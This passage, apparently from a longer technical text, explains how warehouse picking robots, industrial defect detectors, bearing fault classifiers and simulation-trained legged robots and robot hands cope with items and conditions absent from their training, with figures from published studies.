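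Recognising a new item is harder than gripping it. To fill a customer's order, the robot must know which product it is holding, and identifying a product depends on the whole object. Zeng and colleagues matched a photograph of the held item against product pictures of 20 candidates. The version of their network that did best on known items identified 99.7% of them but only 29.5% of new ones. A combined system identified 93.6% of known items and 77.5% of new ones. Robin avoids this problem by scanning a label.

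### The Amazon Picking Challenge

Zeng and colleagues built their robot for a public competition that Amazon ran from 2015 to 2017, first as the Amazon Picking Challenge and later as the Amazon Robotics Challenge. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) describes the first year. Each robot had 20 minutes to take twelve items from a shelf. The organisers chose the items from 25 products that the teams knew in advance. The winner, from the Technische Universität Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. All 26 teams together picked only 36 correct items, and about half the teams scored nothing.

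Even the known products varied. Some of the rubber ducks arrived in a plastic bag, which badly disrupted the robots' vision, and the crayon boxes came in two designs. The organisers let each team choose which version to use, but a warehouse robot would have to handle both.

*Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the ten best teams' average picking score was 38% higher than the year before, although the shelves were more cluttered.

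In 2017 the organisers made half the items in each run new to the teams. Morrison, Tow and colleagues (2017), in *Cartman*, say the teams received these items 45 minutes beforehand, while Zeng and colleagues say 30. Morrison's team photographed each new item in seven poses and retrained the recognition network of their robot, Cartman, for about half an hour, so it had already trained on images of these items when it had to recognise them. Cartman needed no new data to choose where to apply suction, because it used a hand-written formula that favoured flat areas away from an object's edges. But the team specified by hand which items needed fingers instead of suction.

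Zeng and colleagues did not retrain their robot for the new items and gave it only product pictures of them. It was the only robot to put away all 20 items in the stowing round, taking 32 attempts. For two-finger grips it used a hand-written rule because the learned version was not ready in time.

Both robots therefore relied partly on programmed rules to grip unfamiliar objects. These rules worked in cases nobody had listed, as did the sensor comparison on the repaired 737 MAX.

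Cartman won the final, storing 14 of 16 items and then picking all nine available items on its order. Only 63% of its grasp attempts succeeded, while two other finalists reached 78% and 79% but finished seventh and fourth. Morrison and colleagues credit their win largely to the robot's ability to notice errors and recover. It used scales under the bins to check that it had lifted an item of the right weight, and a pressure switch to detect whether the suction cup had sealed. If one suction point failed, it tried the next without taking a new image.

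### Items that still defeat the robots

A suction cup holds an item because the air outside presses harder than the thinner air inside:

holding force = pressure difference × area of the cup

Cartman's suction cup was 40 mm across, an area of about 12.6 cm². If the pump maintains a pressure difference of 50 kilopascals, the cup can hold 63 newtons, enough for a stationary item of about 6 kg. If air leaks through a porous surface and the difference drops to 2 kilopascals, the cup can hold only 250 g. A robot therefore usually needs fingers to pick up gloves and other cloth items.

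Transparent and shiny items cause trouble before the robot tries to grasp them, because its camera can't measure them reliably. Many robots measure depth by projecting infrared light and recording what comes back. Clear plastic lets much of this light through, polished metal reflects it elsewhere and some black materials absorb it, so the software cannot tell how far away the surface is or how it is tilted. Most sensors could not measure a pencil cup made of black wire mesh, and suction could not hold it. Cartman could not pick it up when it lay on its side, even though the team had known about the item well in advance.

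Floppy items change shape after the camera has recorded them. If a robot lifts a book by its cover, the pages hang loose and may catch on the shelf. Hudson and colleagues describe a soft toy in a plastic bag that caught on the edge of a storage bin, bent downwards and slid to the floor. The robot's force sensors did not detect the problem because the toy compressed so easily.

In a tightly packed bin, the camera captures only part of each item, and there may be no room beside the item for a gripper. Neighbouring items can also jam. In one of Hudson and colleagues' examples, the wavy plastic of a partly hidden pack stopped the items around it from sliding together.

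### Amazon's production figures

Li and colleagues compared the learned ranking with the old rules across Amazon's working Robin fleet. The best set of rules succeeded on 92.28% of about 1.16 million picks, and the learned ranking on 93.73% of a similar number. That gain of 1.45 percentage points cut the failure rate by nearly a fifth. They also report a 98% success rate over 200 million production picks with a different version of the ranking, but do not explain why it is so much higher. At 5 million parcels a day, the most the fleet handled during the study, a 98% success rate would still leave 100,000 failures a day.

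Li and colleagues count three main kinds of failure: the software finds no usable pick, the arm drops the parcel, or the arm lifts two at once. Many of the failures the predictor missed came from worn suction cups, which were not among its inputs. A predictor trained on older data also did worse on central picks, scoring 72.5% on the ranking test instead of 75.5%. They attribute this to the age of the data, but the older dataset was also much smaller.

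Stowing is a harder test because the items are not in shipping parcels and the spaces are tight. Amazon stores goods in fabric shelves divided into small bins, with elastic bands across the front. The robot opens the bands, pushes the contents aside with a thin metal plank if necessary, and feeds the new item in from small conveyor belts on its gripper. Hudson and colleagues had people check the outcome of 100,000 attempts:

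- In 85.86%, the robot stowed the item correctly.
- In 9.31%, it could not insert the item but kept hold of it and returned it to the queue.
- In 3.77%, something fell to the floor.
- In 0.24%, it damaged an item, and in 0.82% it left some other fault, such as an item sticking out.

The success rate was 90.7% when the robot inserted an item directly into free space or stacked it, but only 66.7% when it first had to push other items aside. The elastic bands failed to open fully in 4.8% of stows, and these cases accounted for 19% of the drops.

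In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor stowed 243. Inbound Logistics' *Enter* nevertheless describes the robot as slightly faster than the average person. It may refer to a later version, since a learned predictor that the robots did not use in the March comparison raised the rate at one workcell from about 308 to 326 items an hour.

The two groups had slightly different jobs. A person first removes damaged goods and items the robot can't take, such as liquids, and lays the rest on a conveyor. The robot then chooses whichever of up to 32 waiting items suits the available space. One person feeds three robots, which each stow 224 items an hour. Together they stow 672 items per hour of that person's work, nearly three times what a person stows by hand. This figure leaves out the time people spend on dropped items and repairs.

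A related robot takes items out of the same kind of shelf. Amazon calls both Vulcan. 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, reports that between January and March 2025 the robot succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 actual extractions, or 90.9%. However, about 19.4% of requests went to people because the software could not plan a pick at all. If nothing else intervened, the share of requests the robot completed was

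0.806 × 90.9% = 73%

The 90.9% figure covers only the items the robot tried to take. Amazon claims, according to The Robot Report, that Vulcan can handle about 75% of the items in its warehouses, but that figure measures the share of stocked items that are suitable for the robot.

All these production figures come from Amazon, and no outside group appears to have published its own measurements. The figures also average over new and familiar products, so they don't show whether the robots do worse on new ones. For comparison, *Pickalo* (2026) describes a robot that sorted three known kinds of industrial part at about 600 picks an hour and succeeded on 96% to 99% of attempts, depending on the part.

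Amazon has more than a million robots, but most move shelves and goods, and only a few thousand are arms that can pick things up. *CARVS* (2026), a paper on routing warehouse robots, still assigns picking and packing to people because grippers cannot handle every product reliably.

### What a failure costs

A robot that makes 1,000 picks an hour fails ten times an hour if its success rate is 99%, and once if it is 99.9%. Whether ten failures an hour are acceptable depends on what it takes to fix each one.

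Suppose a warehouse worker costs $24 an hour and picks 400 items an hour, roughly the human rate that Morrison and colleagues cite. Each item then costs 6 cents. A robot that costs $20 an hour and picks 1,000 items costs 2 cents an item, which leaves 4 cents an item for dealing with its failures before the worker becomes cheaper. The highest failure rate the warehouse can afford is therefore

4 cents / cost of one failure

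| What a failure involves | Cost | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| A worker spends 90 seconds picking the item | $0.60 | 93.3% |
| A worker spends 10 minutes clearing a jam | $4 | 99% |
| The robot ruins a $20 product | $20 | 99.8% |

A 95% success rate would be good enough in the first case but far too low in the other two. Output also falls if the robot has to stop and wait for help. Ten three-minute stoppages in every 1,000 picks would add half an hour and cut output from 1,000 picks an hour to 667.

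This explains why Hudson and colleagues can tolerate many failed stows but very little damage. At 224 successful stows an hour and the failure rates they measured, each robot would return about 24 items an hour to its queue, which takes time but doesn't require a person. It would also drop about ten items an hour and damage one roughly every hour and a half. The researchers hope to reduce unsuccessful attempts from 9% to 3%, but expect some to remain because the robot is meant to try tight fits.

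Retries can greatly reduce the need for human help. In a test lasting just over seven hours, Cartman failed in 241 of 863 attempts, but it corrected 231 of those failures itself. A person had to step in for the other ten, about once every 43 minutes.

However, retries help only if the next attempt has a reasonable chance of succeeding. Suppose a robot succeeds on 90% of first attempts and may try each item three times. If every attempt has the same independent 10% chance of failing, only one item in a thousand will be left over. But if the robot cannot grip 2% of the items, at least 20 in a thousand will need a person, however often it tries. Cartman's failures were similarly concentrated, with one pair of scissors accounting for 40% of its failed grasps.

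When Vulcan cannot pick an item from a shelf, a mobile robot may have to carry the whole shelf to a human picker, which adds a trip and can worsen congestion.

The robot itself may also cost too much. In October 2025 Amazon introduced Blue Jay, which coordinates several arms at one station. The company said Blue Jay could handle about 75% of the types of items stored at its sites. By February 2026 Amazon had stopped using it, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). BGR's *Amazon Quietly Abandoned Its Robot Innovation* attributes the decision to how expensive and difficult the robot was to make, and to problems fitting it into the warehouse's work.

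## Factory inspection and fault diagnosis under changed conditions

The warehouse robot Cartman could detect a failed grasp and try again, but a machine that inspects parts or diagnoses faults gets no such feedback. If it passes a cracked casting, people may not notice the mistake until the casting breaks. Its error rate in new conditions therefore matters, as does whether anything warns the operator that conditions are new.

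### Inspection without examples of defects

A well-run factory makes few defective parts, and nobody can list all the ways a part might go wrong, so engineers often train a camera system on pictures of good parts alone. The system then flags any part that differs too much from them. This approach, called anomaly detection, deliberately leaves defects out of the training data so that the system can detect them as out-of-distribution.

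Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, introduced a method called PatchCore, which works as follows:

1. A neural network that has already trained on ordinary photographs converts each small patch of an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes how the patch looks.
2. PatchCore stores the vectors from all the pictures of good parts in a memory bank.
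3. It thins out the bank by repeatedly keeping the vector furthest from those it has already kept. This removes near-duplicates but preserves unusual patches that are still normal.
4. For a new part, it measures the distance from each patch's vector to the nearest one in the bank.
5. The largest of these distances, after a small adjustment, is the part's score.
6. If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the part.

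Without the adjustment, the score is

score = max over patches z of ( min over stored vectors m of ‖z − m‖ )

*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) describes a version with 784 patches per image, so 250 pictures of good parts produce 196,000 vectors before thinning. A part's anomaly score is the highest score among its patches, so one scratched patch out of 784 is enough to reject it.

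Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on MVTec AD, a set of 5,354 images covering 15 kinds of product and surface. PatchCore's AUROC was as high as 99.6%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. It does not depend on the threshold used to classify a part as defective.

This result counts against the strict form of the old claim. PatchCore was given no information about what a scratch, a burn or a missing component looks like, yet it ranked parts with such defects above nearly all the good ones. But people still had to supply examples of how a good part can look, now including how it looks under different lamps.

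### Why a dimmer lamp can look like a defect

Suppose the scores of good parts lie between 2 and 3, a scratched part scores 4, and the threshold is 3.2. A lamp then ages and dims, which moves every patch's vector by a distance s. If this movement is at right angles to the differences that were already there, Pythagoras gives the new score:

new score = √(old score² + s²)

With s = 3, the good parts score between 3.6 and 4.2, and the scratched part scores 5. Every good part is above the threshold of 3.2, so the system rejects all of them. The ranking is still correct, and a new threshold of 4.5 would separate the parts again. With s = 10, however, the good parts score up to 10.4 and the scratched one 10.8. The gap has shrunk from 1 to about 0.3, so a little random variation could hide the scratch.

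*ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) measured a similar effect with a detector of this family on pictures of bottles. With the threshold set so that 5% of good bottles would cause a false alarm, adding random noise to the pictures raised the false-alarm rate to 100%. AUROC fell from 100% to 74%, so the noise also made the detector worse at ranking defective bottles above good ones. The test used artificial noise and one kind of object, but a change in lighting can increase the distances in the same way.

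Factories usually prevent the problem by controlling the surroundings, as they do with fixtures for robot arms. *PIAD* (2025) describes the standard practice of placing the part in a space with controlled lighting, in the same pose as the parts used in training.

### MVTec AD 2

By 2025, the leading methods on MVTec AD often differed by less than one percentage point. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a harder set of more than 8,000 high-resolution images in eight categories. It includes transparent vials, overlapping objects, products whose normal appearance varies a lot, and extremely small defects. The best methods tested averaged below 60% on AU-PRO, a measure of how well the areas a system marks as defective cover the actual defects.

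*SuperAD* (2025) reports that each category in the dataset appears in at least four kinds of light, including underexposed and overexposed pictures and some with additional lamps. MVTec, the German software company behind the dataset, provides one test set in regular light and another of the same scenes in varied light. It keeps the correct answers for both on its server, so developers can't adjust their systems to them. Because the scenes are the same, a difference between a system's two scores comes from the lighting, not harder defects.

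Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues (2026), in *SuperADD*, reported the results below. The measure is the pixel F1 score, which combines precision (the share of marked pixels that are really defective) with recall (the share of defective pixels that the system marks):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Regular light | Varied light |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |
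| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| ISVL, the best 2025 challenge entry | 53.81% | 51.43% |
| SuperADD | 57.42% | 54.35% |

A system that finds every defect but marks an area two and a half times as large as the defects has a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 57%, so a score of 57% does not mean that the system misjudges 43% of parts.

EfficientAD loses nearly half its score when the light varies, while SuperADD loses about a twentieth. Like PatchCore, SuperADD compares new images with stored features of good ones, but it extracts the features with a newer and larger network. It also multiplies the pixel values of the training images by random factors between 0.8 and 1.2, so the stored features include those of brighter and darker versions of good parts. The designers therefore anticipated changes in brightness, even if they did not know exactly which lamps the test would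 use.

Some objects also had larger losses than the averages show. SuperADD's score fell from 26.4% to 18.4% for wall plugs and from 11.6% to 0.4% for metal cans, while its score for rice rose slightly. The varied-light set also includes some pictures in familiar light, so the loss in unfamiliar light alone is probably larger than the table suggests. Even in regular light, SuperADD often failed to detect very thin scratches and missing parts, such as the contents of an empty vial.

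These F1 scores cannot be compared with PatchCore's 99.6% on the older dataset, which is an AUROC for whole images. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, used the same measure for both datasets, training and testing one method separately on each. The method, INP-Former, tries to reconstruct each image from its normal features and treats whatever it reconstructs badly as a defect. Its image AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec AD but 63.4% on the public test images of MVTec AD 2, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

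Changed lighting accounts for only part of this fall. On the hidden test sets, INP-Former's AU-PRO was only 34.5% in regular light, and it dropped to 28.5% in varied light. So the near-perfect scores on the older set are due in good part to its easier images. *ISP-AD*, which introduces another inspection dataset, argues that most public datasets favour ideal imaging conditions and so exaggerate how well methods would do in a real factory.

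Settings chosen on the older images also worked less well on the new ones. INP-Former summarises the normal appearance of each image in a few vectors. The default is six because scores on the older datasets stop improving at around that number. On MVTec AD 2, a single vector did better than six, with an AU-PRO of 37.1% in regular light and 34.0% in varied light. These figures come from one training run each, and Liang and Osorio Rivera do not know why a single vector did better.

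### Diagnosing a bearing from its vibration

Bearings support the rotating shafts of motors, pumps and fans. If the outer ring of a ball bearing has a small pit, each ball knocks as it rolls over it. For n balls of diameter d, whose centres lie on a circle of diameter D, the rate in the simplest case is

knocks per second = (n / 2) · (1 − d/D) · (shaft turns per second)

When a bearing has nine balls, each one-fifth as wide as the circle their centers follow, and its shaft turns 30 times a second, the balls hit a pit in the outer ring 4.5 × 0.8 × 30 = 108 times a second. Pits in the inner ring or a ball produce knocks at different rates. An engineer can program a computer to look for these rates, but many researchers now train neural networks on the raw vibration or its frequencies.

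The usual test data come from Case Western Reserve University. Researchers there made pits of several sizes in the inner ring, outer ring or balls of test bearings, then recorded each bearing for about ten seconds under four motor loads. Each faulty bearing has one type of fault and one pit size.

Developers cut each ten-second recording into windows, perhaps ten of one second each. If they assign each window at random, with an 80% chance of going into the training set and a 20% chance of going into the test set, the probability that all ten windows of a recording land in the test set is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Nearly every bearing in the test set is therefore also in the training set, an overlap called leakage. Each bearing and its mounting leave small peculiarities in the vibration, and a network can score well by matching those peculiarities to the right label without having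 learned what a pitted outer ring sounds like in general.

*Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) uses 48 simulated bearings to show that a classifier can score higher by recognising bearings it was trained on. Three measurements indicate the fault. Each averages 1.5 higher in a faulty bearing than in a healthy one, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The other 48 measurements only identify the individual bearing. Averaging the three useful measurements reduces the noise to 1/√3, or about 0.58. The best threshold is halfway between the healthy and faulty averages, 0.75 or 1.3 standard deviations from each, so no method can diagnose more than 90.3% of new bearings correctly. A simple classifier exceeded this limit when tested on bearings from its training set, which it could do only by using the measurements that identify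 them.

They then trained networks on the Case Western data, each on just three recordings, one for each type of fault. They kept each trained network fixed and changed only the test:

| Test recordings | What is new | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The last fifth of the training recordings | Only the moment | 100% |
| The same bearings under other loads | The load | 99.8–100% |
| Other bearings | The bearing, the pit size and usually the load | 63–64% |

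The ranges cover three ways of presenting the vibration to the network. The network is the same in every row, so the fall to 63% cannot be due to a smaller training set. The middle row shows that testing on a different load, which looks like a fair test of new conditions, can be almost as easy for the network as testing on the same recording it was trained on.

Vieira and colleagues prefer AUROC because accuracy depends on how common each fault is in the test data. They cite four earlier studies, on this dataset and others, in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to roughly 40–60% when the data were split by bearing.

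In this test, a different bearing always has a different pit size, so the 63% reflects the effects of both a new bearing and a new pit size. Data from Paderborn University in Germany show a similar pattern for bearings that wore out in long-running tests and have no standard pit sizes. Depending on the form of the input, AUROC was 54–77% on unseen bearings, 87–92% on known bearings under a new operating condition, and 99–100% on repeat recordings. The original Paderborn study reported 98.3% accuracy on bearings not used in training, but Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce that result.

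The loss was much smaller on data from the University of Ottawa, where networks reached 87–90% on unseen bearings. Those data include more bearings with faults, and each bearing appears in both healthy and damaged condition. A network therefore can't diagnose a fault just by recognizing the bearing, which probably discourages that shortcut. When Vieira and colleagues used more bearings for training while keeping the total amount of training constant, scores on unseen bearings rose.

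Programmed knowledge also helped. After training on twelve faulty Case Western bearings, a network reached an AUROC of 74.5% on unseen bearings. A random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, reached 85.1%. It used measurements engineers had chosen, including the strength of the vibration at the calculated knock rates, and the formula for those rates also holds for bearings nobody has recorded.

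Even 85.1% leaves many errors. With the threshold set to catch 90% of outer-ring faults, the random forest raised a false alarm in 42% of the other cases. If those rates held in a plant with 1,000 bearings, ten of which had such a fault, the system would catch nine of the ten and send mechanics to about 415 other bearings.

Flawed splits between training and test data remain common. Of 18 papers from 2025 that Vieira and colleagues examined, eight split the data at random, nine split by operating condition and one did not explain its method. All 18 reported results above 94%. A random split would be reasonable if a plant always monitored the same bearings, but plants replace worn bearings. The Case Western data also make a clean test hard. As *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out, they contain only one healthy set-up, so any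 split of the recordings leaks information between the training and test sets. For a real plant, Vieira and colleagues recommend keeping whole machines out of training where possible.

### Why confidence is a poor alarm

A classifier usually outputs a confidence score with its answer, and a person can check the low-confidence cases. This works only if confidence falls when the input is unfamiliar, but in a common type of network it can rise.

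Consider a network that decides between an inner-ring and an outer-ring fault. It computes a score for each, and the gap g between the two scores determines its confidence in the higher one:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The whole network is then piecewise linear. If we multiply an input by a growing factor t, it eventually stays within one linear piece, where the gap between the two scores is

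g(t) = a·t + b

Unless a is zero, the gap between the two scores grows without limit as t increases, and the confidence approaches 100%. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the original signal (t = 1) has a gap of 2 and a confidence of 88%. If a technician sets the sensor's amplifier ten times too high and the same formula holds throughout, the gap becomes 15.5 and the confidence 99.99998%, even though the stronger signal contains no additional evidence about the fault.

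Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks almost always become highly confident far from their data. The proof concerns inputs that can grow without limit. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence cannot grow arbitrarily high for images, because pixels have a maximum brightness. Rescaling every vibration signal to the same strength would also remove the amplifier's effect, but neither limit makes a network's confidence fall when it should.

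Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on artificial inputs far from the training data. This greatly reduced overconfidence on images and left the error on the original task about the same. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds a "none of the known classes" option and proves that this option outweighs all the others for inputs far enough from the training data. The guarantee does not cover an unfamiliar fault whose signal is close to that of a known fault.

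A classifier without a class for unknown faults has to divide its confidence among the faults it knows, even when a bearing has some other fault. Vieira and colleagues use a separate yes-or-no output for each fault, so the answer can be "no" to all of them. They warn that a bearing with all "no" answers may still have an unknown fault. MYCIN had a similar gap when it recommended only an antibiotic for cholera.

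### Novelty detectors and recalibration

A distance score such as PatchCore's works better than a classifier's confidence on inputs far from the training data, because the score keeps growing as an input moves away from everything in the memory bank. A plant can therefore put a novelty detector that uses such a score in front of a classifier and send unfamiliar cases to a person. But the detector also reacts to changes that don't matter. In Muhamath's test with noisy bottles, it would have sent every good bottle to a person.

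Muhamath tried to separate harmless changes from defects by assuming that a change in light or noise affects most patches similarly, while a defect affects only a few. His method splits the differences between a new image and the memory bank into a broad, shared pattern and a part concentrated in a few patches, then scores only the concentrated part. On the noisy bottles, this brought the false-alarm rate back down from 100% to 5%, although he had used bottles to choose the method's settings.

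He then applied the same settings to photographs of aircraft-engine blades taken with different lighting and viewpoints from those in training. Overall, AUROC rose from 67.8% to 72.9%. The method helped with three types of defect, but for a fourth, called breakdown, AUROC fell from 88.9% to 78.0%. It also fell from 98.9% to 91.3% on clean pictures of four other products. When the method removes the effect of the light, it also discards part of the evidence for broad defects.

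Recalibration replaces this assumption with a few examples from the new conditions. Muhamath describes a method called SPARC that uses up to eight pictures of parts from a new batch, after someone has checked that those parts are good. It estimates from these pictures how the new conditions shift the features at each position in the image, then removes those shifts before the detector runs.

A simpler form of recalibration only moves the threshold. An engineer scores n good parts under the new lamps and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. If the next good part comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n + 1 parts, so

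probability of a false alarm = 1 / (n + 1)

With eight good parts, the average false-alarm rate is 11%, and it takes 99 to bring the rate down to 1%. The calculation involves only good parts, so it holds for any detector, however poor, and doesn't show how many defects the detector will miss. In the lamp example with s = 3, moving the threshold restored perfect separation. On the engine blades, where AUROC was 67.8%, no threshold could catch most defects without also rejecting many good blades.

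Both forms of recalibration assume that the sample contains no defective parts and that conditions stay the same afterwards. If a faulty mould has scratched every part in the sample, the system will treat the scratch as normal. For bearings, a newly installed machine can provide hours of healthy vibration data on its first day, which is enough to recalibrate a novelty detector. But there are no recordings of the machine's own faults until some develop, so a classifier that identifies the type of fault still depends on data from other machines.

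## Legged robots and a robot hand trained only in simulation

When real data are missing, a simulator can expose a robot to conditions it has never met, thousands of times, without breaking anything. But no simulator matches reality exactly, so a robot that learned to walk in one simulated world may fall over in the real one. Domain randomisation addresses this by training the robot's control policy in many different simulated worlds, in the hope that the real one will be close enough to some of them.

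### Domain randomisation

Engineers first choose a range for each property that might differ in reality. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The simulator draws a value for each property, for example a friction coefficient of 0.7, an extra load of 2 kg, a delay of 20 milliseconds between command and movement, and steps 12 cm high.
2. The policy attempts the task in that world. Early in training its movements are close to random.
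3. The simulator scores the attempt, rewarding progress in the commanded direction and penalising falls.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error, makes the movements that led to high scores more likely.

Thousands of simulated robots usually practise in parallel, each with its own draw. If λ stands for one set of values and P for the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy that maximises

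average over λ drawn from P of score(policy, λ)

A policy that moves the same way in every world has to compromise. A foot starts to slip when its sideways push exceeds the friction coefficient times the weight on it. For a 19 kg robot standing on one foot, this limit is about 75 newtons at a friction coefficient of 0.4 and 47 newtons at 0.25. A policy that never pushes harder than 47 newtons won't slip on either surface, but it will be slower than necessary on the one with more grip.

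A policy with a memory of its recent movements can avoid some of this compromise. If a foot travels further than usual after a push, the ground is probably slippery, and the policy can push more gently on the next step. The policy learns this response because it raises the average score, so the engineers don't have to program an estimate of friction.

The engineers still have to decide how wide the ranges should be. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) automated this decision in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. Their training starts in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real robot. Every so often, the algorithm sets one property to an edge of its current range, draws the others as usual and records how well the policy does. Once it has enough results for that edge, it moves the edge outward by a fixed step if their average is above an upper threshold, or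 back in if the average is below a lower one.

The worlds therefore become more varied only as the policy improves. By the end of training, the simulated cube's width ranged from 49 to 66 mm, and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s². Real gravity stays close to 9.8 m/s², but a policy that must work across the whole range cannot depend on the simulator's exact numbers.

### OpenAI's Rubik's Cube hand

Akkaya and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained a policy to solve a Rubik's Cube with one five-fingered robot hand. An existing program calculated which faces to turn, so the policy only had to learn how to handle the cube. Over several months, it accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

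For the main test they started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is as hard as solving it. The full sequence took 26 quarter turns of a face, the most any cube requires, and 17 flips of the whole cube, making 43 steps. They also counted how often the hand completed the first 22 steps, equivalent to solving a cube that needs 15 quarter turns. Each row of the table covers ten trials on the real hand.

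| Training ranges | How the system measured the face angles | Easier scramble | Hardest scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand, two weeks of training | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Widened automatically, two weeks | Sensors inside the cube | 0% | 0% |
| Widened automatically, several months | Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 20% | 0% |

The 20% on the hardest scramble represents two trials. It also reflects the length of the task. If the steps were independent, a hand that completed each step 96.3% of the time would complete 43 in a row only 20% of the time.

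The best policy trained for much longer than the one with hand-set ranges, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the ranges. A simpler task does. Akkaya and colleagues trained two policies to turn a block to one requested orientation after another, up to 50 times. The training time and settings were the same except for the ranges. They measured the overall width of the ranges for d properties as

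width score = (1/d) · Σ ln(upper limit − lower limit)

The automatic ranges scored 0.126 and the hand-set ones at most −0.348, so the automatic ranges were on average at least e^0.474, or about 1.6, times as wide. The two policies did about equally well in simulation, averaging 40.5 successes with the automatic ranges and 42.5 with the hand-set ones, but on the real hand they averaged 13.3 with the automatic ranges and only 2.7 with the hand-set ones.

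Randomisation mattered even more for the network that located the cube in camera images. When it trained without random variation in lighting, colours and camera positions, its estimate of the cube's orientation was off by about 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. With the variation, the errors were 6.5° and 7.8°.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested the real hand under disturbances that were not part of its training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still completed several face turns and flips under each disturbance, but they did not measure success rates, so we don't know how much the disturbances hurt its performance.

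They examined the policy's memory more carefully in simulation. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. When they wiped the memory partway through a trial, the next flip was slower again. They also used a small separate network to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. It was right about half the time at the start of a trial, and over 80% of the time after the hand had manipulated the cube for a few seconds. Its predictions about the cube's mass were only 50–60% accurate, perhaps because mass matters less for this task.

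### A quadruped trained on rigid ground

The following year, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), a group led from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, reported stronger results for walking in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*. They trained a policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, on simulated hills, steps and stairs, all of them rigid. During training they varied the friction, pushed the robot at random and added noise to its sensor readings. The policy used joint sensors and an inertial unit, which tracks how the body turns and accelerates, but no cameras. It had a memory of the last two seconds.

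When they trained such a policy directly, it did not learn to walk. They therefore first trained a teacher policy using facts only the simulator can provide, such as the shape and friction of the ground around each foot. A student policy then learned to reproduce the teacher's actions and internal summary of the terrain from the history of movements alone. Throughout training, an algorithm selected terrain of medium difficulty, which the robot could cross between 50% and 90% of the time.

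The student policy walked the robot through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water without being tuned for any of them. It never failed in a forest, where the robot often fell on loose branches, vegetation and mud under the programmed controller Lee and colleagues used for comparison. The student policy also controlled two robots without a failure in four 60-minute missions at an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. With a 10 kg load, which was almost a quarter of the robot's weight and never part of the simulation, the robot could still climb steps up to 13.4 cm high, but it could not climb any step under the programmed controller.

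Some of this robustness came from memory. When a steady force pushed the simulated robot sideways, it drifted 35.5% less under the policy with two seconds of memory than under one that used only the latest reading. After a foot hit a step, the policy lifted that foot higher on the next swing, a reflex that engineers normally have to program.

These results contradict the strict form of the old claim, because the robot had no rule for mud and its simulated training did not include any. But its blindness was a serious limitation. Lee and colleagues noted that it would walk off a cliff if commanded to.

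A later ANYmal controller added a map of the terrain ahead. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022) reports no falls in any deployment, including a 2.2 km mountain hike. Such a map can be wrong in snow, because the sensors may place the ground at the top of the snow while the legs sink below it. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the engineers deliberately included unreliable maps in the training so that the policy would learn to do without them. They had foreseen that the map would fail, but they did not have to list every cause.

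### Humanoids on sand, mats and gaps

Training on rigid ground does not always prepare a two-legged robot for loose ground. In *GM-Loco*, Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid on rigid ground and others on a model of how loose grains push back against a foot. In a more detailed simulation, the rigid-ground policy crossed loose basalt in 98% of trials but never crossed sand or poppy seeds. The policies trained with the grain model crossed all three every time.

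On a real beach volleyball court, the rigid-ground policy performed as well as the others at speeds up to 1 m/s, got much worse at 1.5 m/s and could not walk at higher speeds. On real basalt, which was rougher and less even than the sand, it lost its balance at every speed tested. Its 98% in simulation therefore did not predict its performance on the real surface. The policies trained with the grain model handled both surfaces at up to 2.5 m/s.

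The four-legged ANYmal had averaged only 0.34 m/s in mud. Kamohara and colleagues explain that a foot moving slowly through sand meets little resistance, so part of ANYmal's success may be due to its low speed and extra legs. A fair comparison would need to test both kinds of robot on the same ground at the same speeds.

A robot can sometimes cross new ground that its training simulation did not model. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid had to cross a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. The researchers repeated each kind of training with different random starting points. The robot fell every time after training with ordinary domain randomisation, but crossed the mat every time when they instead disturbed the torques at its joints during training.

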